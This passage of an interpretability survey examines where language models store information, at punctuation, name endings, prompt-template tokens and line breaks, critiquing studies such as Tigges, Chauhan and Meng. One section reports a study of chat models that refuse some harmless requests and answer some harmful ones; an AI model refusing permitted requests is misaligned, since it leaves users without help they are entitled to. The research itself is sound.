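where the subscript $a$ means that each token counts in proportion to the attention it receives. The variance is positive unless all the activations are equal, so every gap grows. The second derivative is positive when the weighted activations have a longer tail above their average than below it. Gaps near the top then grow faster than the others, which Goldberg and colleagues call tail amplification.

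This doesn't last. With $\gamma = 1$, the token at 2 already gives 85% of its attention to itself, which leaves little variance to widen the upper gap. If the same head acts repeatedly, attention settles on the highest and lowest tokens. All the tokens on one side then gain nearly the same amount, and the ratios between them approach 1. On this account, SuperActivators belong to an early stage of this process, and real models stay in that stage because they have too few layers and too much interference from other components.

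By widening the gaps, the head makes the top token easier to tell from background noise, but it doesn't concentrate the concept on fewer tokens. The shares in the example start at one third and two thirds, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. After the step with $\gamma = 0.2$, the two tokens that began at zero have shares too, and the entropy is 1.59 bits. Each of those two tokens gained 0.375, and subtracting that amount from all four tokens' values brings the entropy back to 0.92 bits.

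Some evidence from real models supports the theory. Goldberg and colleagues searched for heads that both select and write along a concept direction more strongly than along random directions. They found at least one for every concept in every model, with a median of six. The search tests only the best candidate at each depth, so there may be more. They then removed heads one by one, starting with the best aligned, and measured the gap between the top 5 per cent of tokens and the middle of the range. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, this shrank the gap more than removing heads in random order did. These heads therefore help to produce the upper tail, although the experiment doesn't test whether the models' outputs depend on that tail. The theory also needs an uneven profile to begin with, and Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain its source. In text, an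 obvious candidate is the starting vector of a word such as "hates".

### What the causal mask changes

The update rule sums over all the tokens, including later ones. That suits CLIP's image encoder, which has no causal mask, but not Llama when it processes text. With the mask, the same activations give different results when their order changes (again with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$).

| Activations in order | After one step, no mask | After one step, with mask |
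|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.375, 0.375, 1.446, 2.520 | 0, 0, 1.190, 2.520 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2.520, 1.446, 0.375, 0.375 | 3.000, 1.775, 0.500, 0.375 |

Tokens without the concept now gain some of it only if they come after a token that has it. The first token after the concept gains more than the next one, because its average includes fewer zeros. A head like this would add some of the concept to any token that follows, whether it is a comma or a word.

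The theorem also fails with a mask. Without a mask, if one token's activation starts higher than another's, it always stays higher. But if three tokens have activations of 1, 2 and 0.9 in that order, a masked step raises the first to 1.5 and the third to 1.573, because only the third can attend to the second. Goldberg and colleagues extend their proofs to heads with a limited amount of noise in the attention scores, but this doesn't cover a mask, which changes some scores to minus infinity. Their measurements on text don't depend on the theorem, but the explanation for those measurements is incomplete.

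Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) propose a theory in *Spectral Principal Paths* that is compatible with the causal mask because it is about the last token, which can attend to the whole sequence. They give each token its own concept strength at the input and show how first-layer attention adds these up at the last token. As stated, though, the theory gives every token some of the concept before the first layer, which can't be true of a comma, because its starting vector is the same in every text. Their experiments also collect vectors only from the last token, so they have no data on how the concept is spread over the others.

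### Are the strongest tokens words or punctuation?

Knowing which tokens are SuperActivators would help show where models store a clause. They might be words like "thank" and "hates", or the full stops after them. The detection scores are compatible with either, and Goldberg and colleagues don't say which. They do find that, after allowing for differences in text length, SuperActivators are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. This rules out a detector that works mainly from the opening or closing tokens. But full stops would produce much the same even spread as content words, because sentences end throughout a text.

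The missing analysis would sort the SuperActivators by part of speech and compare the proportions with those in the labelled spans. If punctuation made up, say, 12 per cent of the tokens in the spans but 30 per cent of the SuperActivators, the concept would be collecting at punctuation. The same count for the tokens just outside the spans would show how much of the concept has moved beyond the words that express it.

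### Concept footprints in a vision model

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) break concepts down by type of token in the image model DINOv2. The version they use turns an image into 261 tokens: 256 patches, one class token like the one in BERT, and four registers, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. To find the concepts, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their dictionary has 32,000 directions, and the network uses about eight for each token.

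For each direction, they measure how its activation is distributed over token positions across 1.4 million images. They call the entropy of this distribution the concept's footprint, which can be at most about 8 bits for 261 positions. The footprint describes the spread over the whole dataset, which can differ from the spread within one image. For example, if a concept occupies exactly one of four positions in each image, and each position equally often, its entropy is zero in every image but its footprint is 2 bits. A high footprint therefore means only that the concept can appear anywhere.

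Most of the concepts have high footprints. Some of those with low footprints belong to a part of the image, such as the left side or the bottom edge. Only one concept occurs exclusively at the class token. It is active in every image and seems to do little more than identify the class token. Hundreds of concepts occur exclusively at the registers, and the ones that Fel and colleagues inspected describe the image as a whole, including its lighting, motion blur, artistic style and lens distortion. DINOv2 thus keeps much global information at tokens with no local content to represent.

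The class token can also have any of the concepts that occur at other tokens, so these counts don't mean that it is nearly empty. The counts also depend partly on the autoencoder, because its training forces it to describe each vector with very few directions. Goldberg and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own study. How much of the upper tail they used made little difference for concepts from sparse autoencoders, and they think training may already have made the activations sparse.

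A register is also a special case, because DINOv2 learned it as an extra token from the start, whereas a comma is part of the text and has a grammatical function. But Fel and colleagues also find information away from its source at ordinary patches. For several types of object, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three concepts that contribute most to recognising the object is active nearly everywhere except on the object itself. This concept disappears when they mask the animal, so it isn't a background detector. A patch of grass can therefore carry the information that a rabbit is elsewhere in the picture. A heatmap of the concept would look like evidence that DINOv2 recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

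## What happens when punctuation activations are changed

Researchers have changed the vectors at punctuation marks and found good evidence that the small Pythia models use the sentiment stored there. The results for logical reasoning vary a great deal between models, and some of this variation may come from the method.

### Two commas in a mood story

Tigges and colleagues introduced the term "summarization motif" for a pattern in which a model gathers information at a token with no sentiment of its own and later reads it from there. They first noticed it when GPT-2 small was completing reviews like "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". They traced the task to nine attention heads. Two of these write sentiment to the last "movie", and later heads read it from there as well as from "horrible" and "hated".

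The sentence about John and parties comes from the paper's harder task, in which the model has to keep track of two people. A second sentence in the same form might be about Mary, who loves parties, and the story ends with "John feels very". The measure is the difference between the logits for "excited" and "nervous", where a logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before the softmax. To get this right, the model has to know who hates parties, not just that the story so far contains something negative.

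Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model Tigges and colleagues tried that could do the task. Some of its heads attend mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words before it. These heads write to the second "John" and to "feels", and later heads read from those positions. To measure how much of the information comes through the comma, Tigges and colleagues patched the value vectors, which the heads copy, with those from a story where John loves parties. When they patched only the words, they kept the commas at their original values, because a change at "hates" would otherwise reach the comma too. They also froze the attention weights so that the model couldn't respond to a patched comma by attending elsewhere.

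| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, including the commas | −75% |
| Words only, with the commas held fixed | −38% |
| The two commas only | −37% |

So the two commas matter about as much as all the words before them put together. It is tempting to read the near-perfect sum (38 + 37 = 75) as a sign that the model keeps two separate copies of the information, but the method makes a sum like this likely. With fixed attention weights, the output of a head at position $i$ changes by

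$$\Delta o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \in P} a_{ij}\,(\tilde v_j - v_j)\Big) W_O$$

where $P$ is the set of patched positions and $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector from the other story. Within one head, the effects of patching the words and patching the commas therefore always add up. Only the rest of the network, such as the feed-forward networks, could upset the sum.

Freezing the attention weights also limits the conclusion. In a normal run, a change at the comma would alter its key as well as its value, and later heads might attend to "hates" instead. Freezing prevents that adjustment, so the experiment measures how much of the information normally travels through the commas, not how well Pythia would manage if the commas became useless. It also excludes any effect of sentiment on where the heads attend, which may be one reason why even the full patch removes only 75 per cent.

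### When the question comes later

In another version of the task, each preference ends with a full stop, and irrelevant sentences follow ("He has a red hat and wears it everywhere"). Tigges and colleagues patched the full stops and the phrases before them separately, then divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
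|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 extra tokens, changing the activations at the full stop has a 15 per cent larger effect than changing those at the phrase it ends. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries stored at punctuation may become more important as models handle longer contexts.

However, a ratio can rise either because the model relies more on the full stop or because it relies less on the phrase while the full stop's effect stays the same. If patching the full stops always moved the logit difference by 10 points, a fall in the phrases' effect from about 34 points to about 9 would produce the same ratios. The ratios also leave out other tokens in the extra sentences that could hold John's preference, such as "He" and the next full stop. And 22 tokens is a short distance compared with the thousands in a long document.

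Something other than distance also affects the ratio. In the original stories, the ratio for commas is 37 ÷ 38, or 0.97, even though only a few words separate the comma from the end of its sentence. For a full stop with nothing after it, the ratio is 0.29. Either Pythia uses commas more than full stops, or the continuation ("and avoids them whenever possible") affects the ratio.

### Commas in film reviews

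Templates put a comma exactly where a summary would be useful, so Tigges and colleagues also tested Pythia-2.8b on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains one-sentence film reviews with human sentiment labels. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and checked whether the model preferred "positive" or "negative" as the next word. They kept only reviews that had a comma and that Pythia classified correctly, so accuracy was 100 per cent before any activations were changed.

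| What they removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 38 points |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 18 points |
| Everything particular to each comma (mean ablation) | 17% | 19 points |
| Random directions at every token | under 1% | under 1 point |

With two possible answers, guessing gets 50 per cent right, so 50 of the 100 points are above chance. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere lowers accuracy by 38 points, or 76 per cent of those 50. Removing it only at commas lowers accuracy by 18 points, or 36 per cent. The abstract describes the comma effect as "nearly half" of the whole effect, which is correct for accuracy, since 18 ÷ 38 is 47 per cent. The 36 per cent is a share of the 50 points above chance, though it is easily misread as a share of the 76 per cent.

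Measured by logit difference, the commas' share is only a quarter (18 ÷ 71). Accuracy changes only when the model's preference crosses from one answer to the other, so a small shift can change Pythia's answer on a review where its preference was weak but not on one where it was strong. A quarter is probably the better estimate of how much sentiment the commas contribute, while "nearly half" is probably the better estimate of how often their contribution affects the answer. Neither number is a strict share, because the effects of separate ablations don't necessarily add up.

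Replacing the whole comma vector with an average does about as much damage as removing only the sentiment direction, so nearly everything in the commas that helps with this task seems to lie along that direction. Replacing a vector with an average (mean ablation) also disrupts the model less than setting it to zero, which makes the result more credible. The effect is large even though the commas were not specially chosen. In "a funny, moving film", the comma comes before half of the praise.

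The random directions are a weak control because most random directions in a large space have little to do with what the model is computing. A better comparison would remove the sentiment direction at an equal number of other tokens, such as the word after each comma. If that also caused an 18-point drop, the commas would be useful but no more so than those tokens. Tigges and colleagues also warn that their method for finding the sentiment direction, which tunes it for the largest effect on the output, may overfit a dataset or push activations outside their normal range.

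Sentiment is fairly easy to store because a single word often determines it, while truth usually depends on a whole clause. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that language models also represent truth linearly, so researchers could apply the same directional tests to it.

### Answering logical questions without punctuation

Chauhan and Geiger (2024) reported in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* that a fine-tuned GPT-2 gathers crucial information about facts and rules at full stops. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) then compared three models in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. The published version, *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (2026), keeps the main results and adds the accuracy before fine-tuning.

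The models answer questions from RuleTaker, a dataset of simple reasoning problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The possible answers are true, false and unknown. Chauhan and colleagues set the vectors at all the full stops and the question mark to zero, one layer at a time. If accuracy collapses, they call the punctuation necessary in that layer. They also do the reverse, setting every vector except those at the punctuation to zero, and call the punctuation sufficient if accuracy stays high.

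| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.3 billion | 2 billion |
| Context window (tokens) | 1,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 27% | 44% | 45% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Layers where punctuation is both necessary and sufficient | 5 of 12 | 1 of 24 | None |

DeepSeek's one layer is the first. In Gemma, punctuation is sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17 (counting from zero, as in the paper) but is never both necessary and sufficient. Chauhan and colleagues set no numerical threshold for high or low accuracy, so the counts depend partly on their judgement.

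All three models were poor at the task before fine-tuning, so the results describe models that had just learned to solve one kind of puzzle from text in which every fact and rule ends with a full stop. Fine-tuning may have strengthened their use of full stops or even created it. This can't explain Pythia's use of commas, because Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia without fine-tuning it.

### The question mark and the answer

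The five layers in GPT-2 are the last five, 7 to 11. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the question mark and the full stops separately, the question mark was necessary and sufficient in all five layers and in layer 4. The full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4 but not sufficient there.

In the quoted prompts, the question mark is the last token, so its final vector produces the answer. After the last layer, the answer depends only on this vector, so zeroing it must destroy the answer and zeroing all the others can't change it. The same is true a few layers earlier if the model has already moved the information used for the answer to the last position. The result for layers 7 to 11 may therefore only show that GPT-2 has done this by layer 7. A prompt that ended in "Answer" might give the same result for the word "Answer". Adding a word after the question mark would test this easily.

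The position that the answer comes from may also explain some of the difference between models. In DeepSeek, punctuation is sufficient in the last layer but not necessary. If the intervention acted on the final vectors and the answer came from the question mark, punctuation would have to be both sufficient and necessary. Perhaps DeepSeek's answer comes from a later token, added by the tokenizer or prompt format, that can still attend to the punctuation after the intervention. The comparison between GPT-2 and DeepSeek would then partly reflect how the prompts end.

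It is also hard to explain why accuracy is high in layer 7 of GPT-2 when only the full stops keep their vectors. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information passes from the full stops to the question mark in this layer. But the full stops come before the question, so the causal mask prevents them from containing anything about it. With the question's vectors set to zero, GPT-2 should have no information about what the question is. It may be able to get many answers right from the facts and rules alone, or the prompts may contain a full stop after the question. Until someone finds out which, this result is poor evidence that full stops store the facts.

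### What zeroing does to attention

Setting a vector to zero removes its information, but it also changes how much attention each token gets. Suppose a head at the question mark gives a full stop a score of 3 and each of nine other tokens a score of 0. The full stop gets 69 per cent of the attention, and the other nine share 31 per cent. If we ignore normalisation and bias terms, a zeroed full stop has a key of zero and so a score of 0, and all ten tokens get 10 per cent each. The head loses the information it took from the full stop, and the other nine tokens' combined share rises from 31 to 90 per cent. The head's output would therefore change even if the full stop's value vector had already been zero, as it nearly is at some attention sinks.

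This may explain an odd result in layer 4. Keeping only the question mark leaves accuracy high, so its vector must already contain enough to answer the question. Yet zeroing only the full stops makes accuracy low, even though the question mark is untouched. The low accuracy therefore can't come from losing information that only the full stops held.

Chauhan and colleagues propose that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops, and restored one in fifteen, one in five, one in two, then four in five of the other tokens. Accuracy fell as they restored more. This would be expected if heads that normally attend to full stops spread their attention over the remaining tokens. Attention to zeroed tokens adds almost nothing, so the question mark's information survives, but attention to restored tokens adds a lot of irrelevant material.

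Zeroing can also prevent a full stop from becoming a summary, because the zeroed vector loses the query it would normally use to gather information. If the full stop normally collects "Harry is tall" over several layers, zeroing it in layer 0 may stop that process before it has properly begun. Full stops can therefore be necessary in layer 0 even if they hold little of the sentence there.

Chauhan and colleagues tested both necessity and sufficiency because later components can compensate for a zeroed activation. The sufficiency test is even further from normal input, since it zeroes nearly every vector in the text. Mean ablation would avoid much of this problem, because the average activation for a full stop still produces a full stop's key and query but carries no information about Harry.

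### Swapping one full stop for another

Chauhan and colleagues also run a patching experiment, in which they replace a vector instead of setting it to zero. They take one text that begins "Dave is nice" and another that begins "Ben is purple". They copy the vector at the full stop after "Ben is purple" to the full stop after "Dave is nice", then ask the model "Is Ben purple?" The first text doesn't mention Ben before the question, so if the model says he is purple, it must have got this from the copied vector.

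The swap works best in layer 4 of GPT-2. In DeepSeek, the answer matches the second text slightly over 20 per cent of the time in the early layers, about 60 per cent in layer 4, and 20 per cent again afterwards. In Gemma, swapping the full stop has a negligible effect. Chauhan and colleagues also swapped the sentence's words but not its full stop. This has a strong effect in the early layers of all three models and a much weaker effect later. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the words lose their influence at about the layer where the full stop has the most influence. The researchers infer that the first four layers move information from the sentence to its full stop.

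By the last layer, a swap at an early full stop can't affect the answer, because no attention remains to carry the change forward. DeepSeek's 20 per cent in late layers is therefore a baseline, the rate at which its ordinary answers happen to match the expected ones. The match rate in layer 4 is about 40 points above that. In another of their experiments, they changed "nice" to "great" in rules such as "All blue things are nice", and the match was around 40 per cent in every layer of DeepSeek and Gemma. Because the rate is the same even in the last layer, it looks more like a baseline, with the swap having little effect anywhere. They instead conclude that the models revisit the word throughout.

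The scoring may also count some failed swaps as successes. In one sample problem, the original answer is "true" and the expected answer after the swap is "unknown", so a swap that destroyed the original fact without transferring a new one could still produce the expected answer. "Is Ben purple?" is a better test because the model needs the new fact to say yes. Separate results for the two types of question would make the 60 per cent easier to interpret.

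Even so, the rise and fall at layer 4 is the best evidence in the study that a full stop can carry a fact. Zeroing can't explain it, and neither can the model's final answer position, since the first full stop comes long before the question. The short peak in DeepSeek also implies that the fact moves to later tokens almost at once. Someone who tested only the middle layers would conclude that the full stop had no role.

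### Why the models might differ

GPT-2 depends on punctuation more than DeepSeek does, and Gemma hardly seems to depend on it. Chauhan and colleagues offer several explanations, which they call speculative. Smaller models with shorter context windows may have to compress information early. Gemma may be different because its training used distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Normalisation or the training objective may also lead some models to spread information more widely.

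The context-window explanation doesn't fit their own figures. They rank the windows from smallest to largest as GPT-2, DeepSeek, Gemma, which would match the results, but their table of model properties gives DeepSeek 16,000 tokens and Gemma 8,000. The explanation also conflicts with the suggestion from Tigges and colleagues that longer contexts make summaries more important. Model size doesn't clearly explain the results either, because Pythia-2.8b is larger than all three models and still relies on commas in film reviews. The tasks differ, so this doesn't rule out an effect of size, but it shows that a model needn't be small to rely on punctuation. Comparing three models that differ in size, window, training data and architecture can't show which of these views is right.

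The models were also fine-tuned differently, which Chauhan and colleagues don't discuss as a possible cause. They retrained all of GPT-2's parameters, but for DeepSeek and Gemma they used LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weights. Full retraining can change where a model stores facts much more than LoRA can, which may be why GPT-2 came to rely on full stops. The appendix also describes their GPT-2 as a version already fine-tuned to write patent claims, while the main text says that they began with vanilla models. Using one fine-tuning method on several sizes of a single model family, such as Pythia, would remove most of these differences.

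In Gemma, too, swapping the words of the first sentence has much less effect in later layers, so by then the model must be getting the information from other tokens. The information may be spread over the full stop and the first few tokens of the next sentence. Swapping only the full stop would then do little, because the neighbouring tokens would still hold the original fact. Swapping these tokens together, then each one alone, would test this.

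All these experiments use models from 2024 or earlier. The edits by McCoy and colleagues described earlier used a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, but they changed the input tokens that varied between examples and didn't isolate punctuation. Current models may use full stops and commas much as Pythia does, or they may spread the same information over so many tokens that changing one makes little difference.

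## Storage at name endings, prompt-template tokens and line breaks

Researchers have found that models gather information not only at punctuation but also at the last token of a name, at the labels and separators between worked examples in a prompt, at the fixed tokens that close a user's message, and at line breaks. Like a full stop, most of these tokens mean little by themselves and come at the end of something. In at least one task, however, the model relies on a content word even though a later token holds the same information.

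### Facts at the last token of a name

GPT-2's tokenizer splits "The Space Needle" into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". If the prompt continues "is in downtown", the model has to put these pieces together and recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the tokens where this happens. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. They run the prompt normally, then run it again with random noise in the starting vectors of the name. In a final run they keep the noise but restore the original vector at one position and layer. If $P$ is the probability of the right answer, then

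$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{noise}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noise}}$$

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, or 47 per cent of the loss. So the vector at a fragment like "le" can carry much of the information the model needs to complete a fact about the Space Needle.

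Most of this effect comes from the feed-forward networks. Restoring their outputs at the last token of the name recovers up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovers only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward outputs at their noisy values, restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped. They infer that the early vector identifies the subject, feed-forward networks in the middle layers add facts about it, and attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt. The information collected at the end of a name was therefore learned in training, unlike the information at the comma after "John hates parties", which comes from the preceding text.

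In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) converted the vector at the last token of a subject's name into a ranking of the model's vocabulary. They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, the share rises through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. For the average of the name's starting vectors, it is only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. Cancelling the early feed-forward updates in GPT-2 XL cuts the share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling the attention updates cuts it by less than 30 per cent.

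The measure counts words related to the subject, even if they don't describe it accurately. For "Iron Man", the top tokens include "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Geva and colleagues also measured the token after the name, a kind of comparison missing from the full-stop experiments. That token also has access to the whole name, but its share is substantially lower. Access to the whole name is therefore not enough to explain the storage at the name's last token, although the vocabulary ranking is only an approximate way to read a vector.

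To test whether GPT-2 uses this vector, the researchers blocked attention from the last position in the prompt to various earlier tokens. The table gives the percentage of queries in which at least one layer's attention output pointed most strongly to the model's answer.

| What the last position can't attend to | Queries where attention supplies the answer |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 68.2% |
| The last token of the name | 37.7% |
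| Every token of the name | 30.2% |
| Everything except the last token of the name and itself | 44.4% |

Blocking the whole name lowers the score by 38 points, and blocking only its last token lowers it by 30.5. However, the answer's average rank in the last token's vector is only about 1,000, so the attention heads have to select it from many other associations.

When a prompt begins with the name, the causal mask prevents the name's last token from attending to the question that follows, so that token can hold only general information about the subject. The output of some attention heads also depends little on the question. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that extract "basketball" from Michael Jordan's name even when the question is about his country.

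Causal tracing gives similar results in other models from the same period. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) again finds that feed-forward networks at the last token of the name matter in GPT-J. It also finds that attention at that token has a strong effect in the earliest layers, probably because the model is joining the pieces of the name. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) reports much the same pattern for GPT-J and Llama-2 7B.

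Researchers are less sure which layers store the facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) points out that tracing usually restores several neighbouring layers at once, ten in one of its examples. According to Geva and colleagues, Hase and colleagues also changed facts by editing weights outside the places tracing had picked out. This is a serious problem for claims about which layers store a fact, but less so for claims about which tokens carry it. A layer applies the same weights at every position, so editing a different layer doesn't show that a different token carries the fact.

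### What fades at the end of a name

As the last token of a name gains information about the subject, it seems to lose information about the individual tokens in the name. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on vectors from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify each vector's own token and the neighbouring tokens. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes quickly get worse at identifying both "Star" and "Wars" in the early layers, but they show no such drop at "Star". Words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern" (n, ort, he, astern), show the same drop at their last token.

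Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name. This fits the Space Needle results, but a more powerful decoder, like those McCoy and colleagues trained on full stops, might still recover "Star" from "Wars".

The effect also isn't specific enough to identify the units that a model treats as words. Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score, which they used to pick out groups of tokens in 500 Wikipedia articles. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9 per cent of the groups were multi-token words or named entities, but in Llama-3-8b only 5 per cent were. Llama-3 has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary, so it splits fewer words, and many of its groups were longer phrases. All of this evidence comes from testing Llama models on English text and on names they had already learned.

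### Labels and templates in worked examples

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. For instance, a prompt might contain several film reviews, each followed by "Sentiment:" and the word "Positive" or "Negative", and end with a new review for the model to label.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, propose that early layers gather information about each example at its label and that later layers read it from there. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on classifying sentiment, emotion, news topics and types of question. Stopping the labels from attending to earlier text in the first five layers changed the models' answers greatly. Doing so in the last five layers had little effect, and so did isolating random other words. The results were similar with labels unrelated in meaning to the task, so the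 labels' ordinary meaning can't explain them.

Wang and colleagues then kept only part of the examples' activations and discarded the rest. "Formatting" here means tokens such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:".

| What the model keeps from the examples | Accuracy, GPT2-XL | Accuracy, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Activations at labels and formatting | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Activations at formatting and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
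| The same, with the best of 20 random choices | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Only the text of the labels and formatting | 38.8% | 40.8% |

The activations at the labels and formatting do much better than the same tokens as plain text, so they must contain something from the reviews or questions before them. But in GPT-J, the best random choice of words comes within about three points of the labels. The activations at the labels alone aren't enough, because without the formatting the models tend to produce common words like "the". Wang and colleagues don't report a test with the formatting alone, so it's unclear how much of the task the labels hold.

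*Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separated the other tokens more carefully. The model processed the whole prompt, but the final test item could attend only to the labels and one other group of tokens from the examples. The groups were content words, stopwords (which here include punctuation), and template tokens such as "Article:", "Answer:" and line breaks. The next table gives average accuracy over six classification datasets.

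| Model | No examples | Content words | Stopwords and punctuation | Template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.0% | 37.9% | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.3% | 39.2% | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5% | 49.5% | 77.9% | 79.2% |

Llama 2 7B gets 70.7 per cent with the full examples, so the template tokens and labels alone work almost as well. The other two models do worse with access to the content words than with no examples.

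Part of this effect must come from the form of the answer. On a news dataset with four topics, Llama 2 7B gets 0.9 per cent right when it can attend only to the content words and labels. Random guessing would get 25 per cent, so the model is probably not answering with one of the four topics. Template tokens might help mainly by showing what an answer should look like. Bai and colleagues also cut the flow of information between groups of tokens and conclude that content words contribute indirectly, through information that the template tokens and stopwords collect from them. If so, the commas and "Answer:" would summarize the content as well as mark the format.

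### The colon before the answer

Hendel and colleagues had earlier shown that a single vector can sometimes replace the examples. Suppose a prompt gives pairs of opposites in the form "Q: hot A: cold" and ends with a new word and "A:". Researchers save a middle-layer vector, called a task vector, at the last colon and insert it at the colon of a prompt with no examples. The model then often gives the opposite of the word in that prompt. Function vectors, which Todd and colleagues build from the outputs of several attention heads, have a similar effect.

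In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested where such vectors form in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They tried the same transfer from "Q", the colon after it, the line break before "A", and "A", looking for the best layer each time. None of these four tokens worked reliably, but the colon after "A" did. A linear probe on any of the four could still identify which of 14 tasks the examples showed. The main findings also held for Qwen3 models and for function vectors.

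Here, a probe can decode the information at many positions, but it can be transferred from only one. Two things help explain the difference. Decoding is easy, since words in French or lists of fruit may give the task away. The last colon is also where the model produces the answer, so a vector inserted there can affect the output directly, whereas one inserted at "A" has to reach the colon through attention.

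A single vector isn't enough for every task. On two tasks that involve counting colours or fruit, the task vector recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with 32 examples. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that most of this research uses tasks that are easy to infer and have one-token answers. Li and colleagues also tried longer answers, such as three opposites in a row, and the vector's influence faded from one part of the answer to the next.

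Separators don't always have this role either. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) takes the task vector from an arrow between each input and output, and conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples. But in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a small transformer trained from scratch developed task vectors only when there was nothing between the input and the output. On linear regression, it stored the task at the outputs. The storage site therefore depends on the format the model was trained on.

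### The end of a chat prompt

Chat models receive a user's message inside a template, whose fixed tokens mark where the message ends and the reply begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token after it. They used Llama-2-chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. Both positions can attend to the whole instruction.

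Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, which makes it hard to tell a signal for harmfulness from a signal for refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions, meaning harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. At each position and layer, they found the average vector for harmful requests that the model refused ($\mu_1$) and for harmless requests that it answered ($\mu_2$). They then compared each exception's vector $h$ with both:

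$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_1) - \cos(h, \mu_2)$$

A positive score means the vector points more toward the refused harmful requests. At the last instruction token, the exceptions group mainly by harmfulness, so a harmless request is usually closer to other harmless ones even if the model goes on to refuse it. At the last template token, the exceptions group by refusal instead. Grouping by refusal starts in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2.

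Refusal is expected to show up at the last position, where the model chooses the first word of its reply. The harmfulness result is more interesting, because the model produces no reply at the last instruction token. Zhao and colleagues found that requests grouped by harmfulness more clearly at that token than at the other positions they checked. However, their main comparison averages over many requests, so it shows which signal dominates at each position but doesn't rule out the presence of the other. A researcher who measured only the final template token could still mistake refusal for harmfulness.

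### Planning a rhyme at a line break

Information at the end of a line can also concern what comes next. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features (directions that stand for particular concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit", another possible rhyme, were already active at the line break, before the model began writing the second line.

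Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit". Adding a feature for "green" instead made it write a line that led up to "green". The features at the line break therefore affect the earlier words in the line as well as the last one. This is stronger evidence of planning than the paragraph experiments by Pochinkov and colleagues, which didn't alter the model's plan.

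A line break is a natural place to store a plan for the rhyme, since the rhyme is known by then and every word of the next line can attend to the break. But the plan may be there simply because the break is the last position before the model starts writing. In the prompts that Li and colleagues used, the line break before "A" was a poor source of task vectors, so line breaks don't always hold what the model will need next.

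### When the model uses the object word

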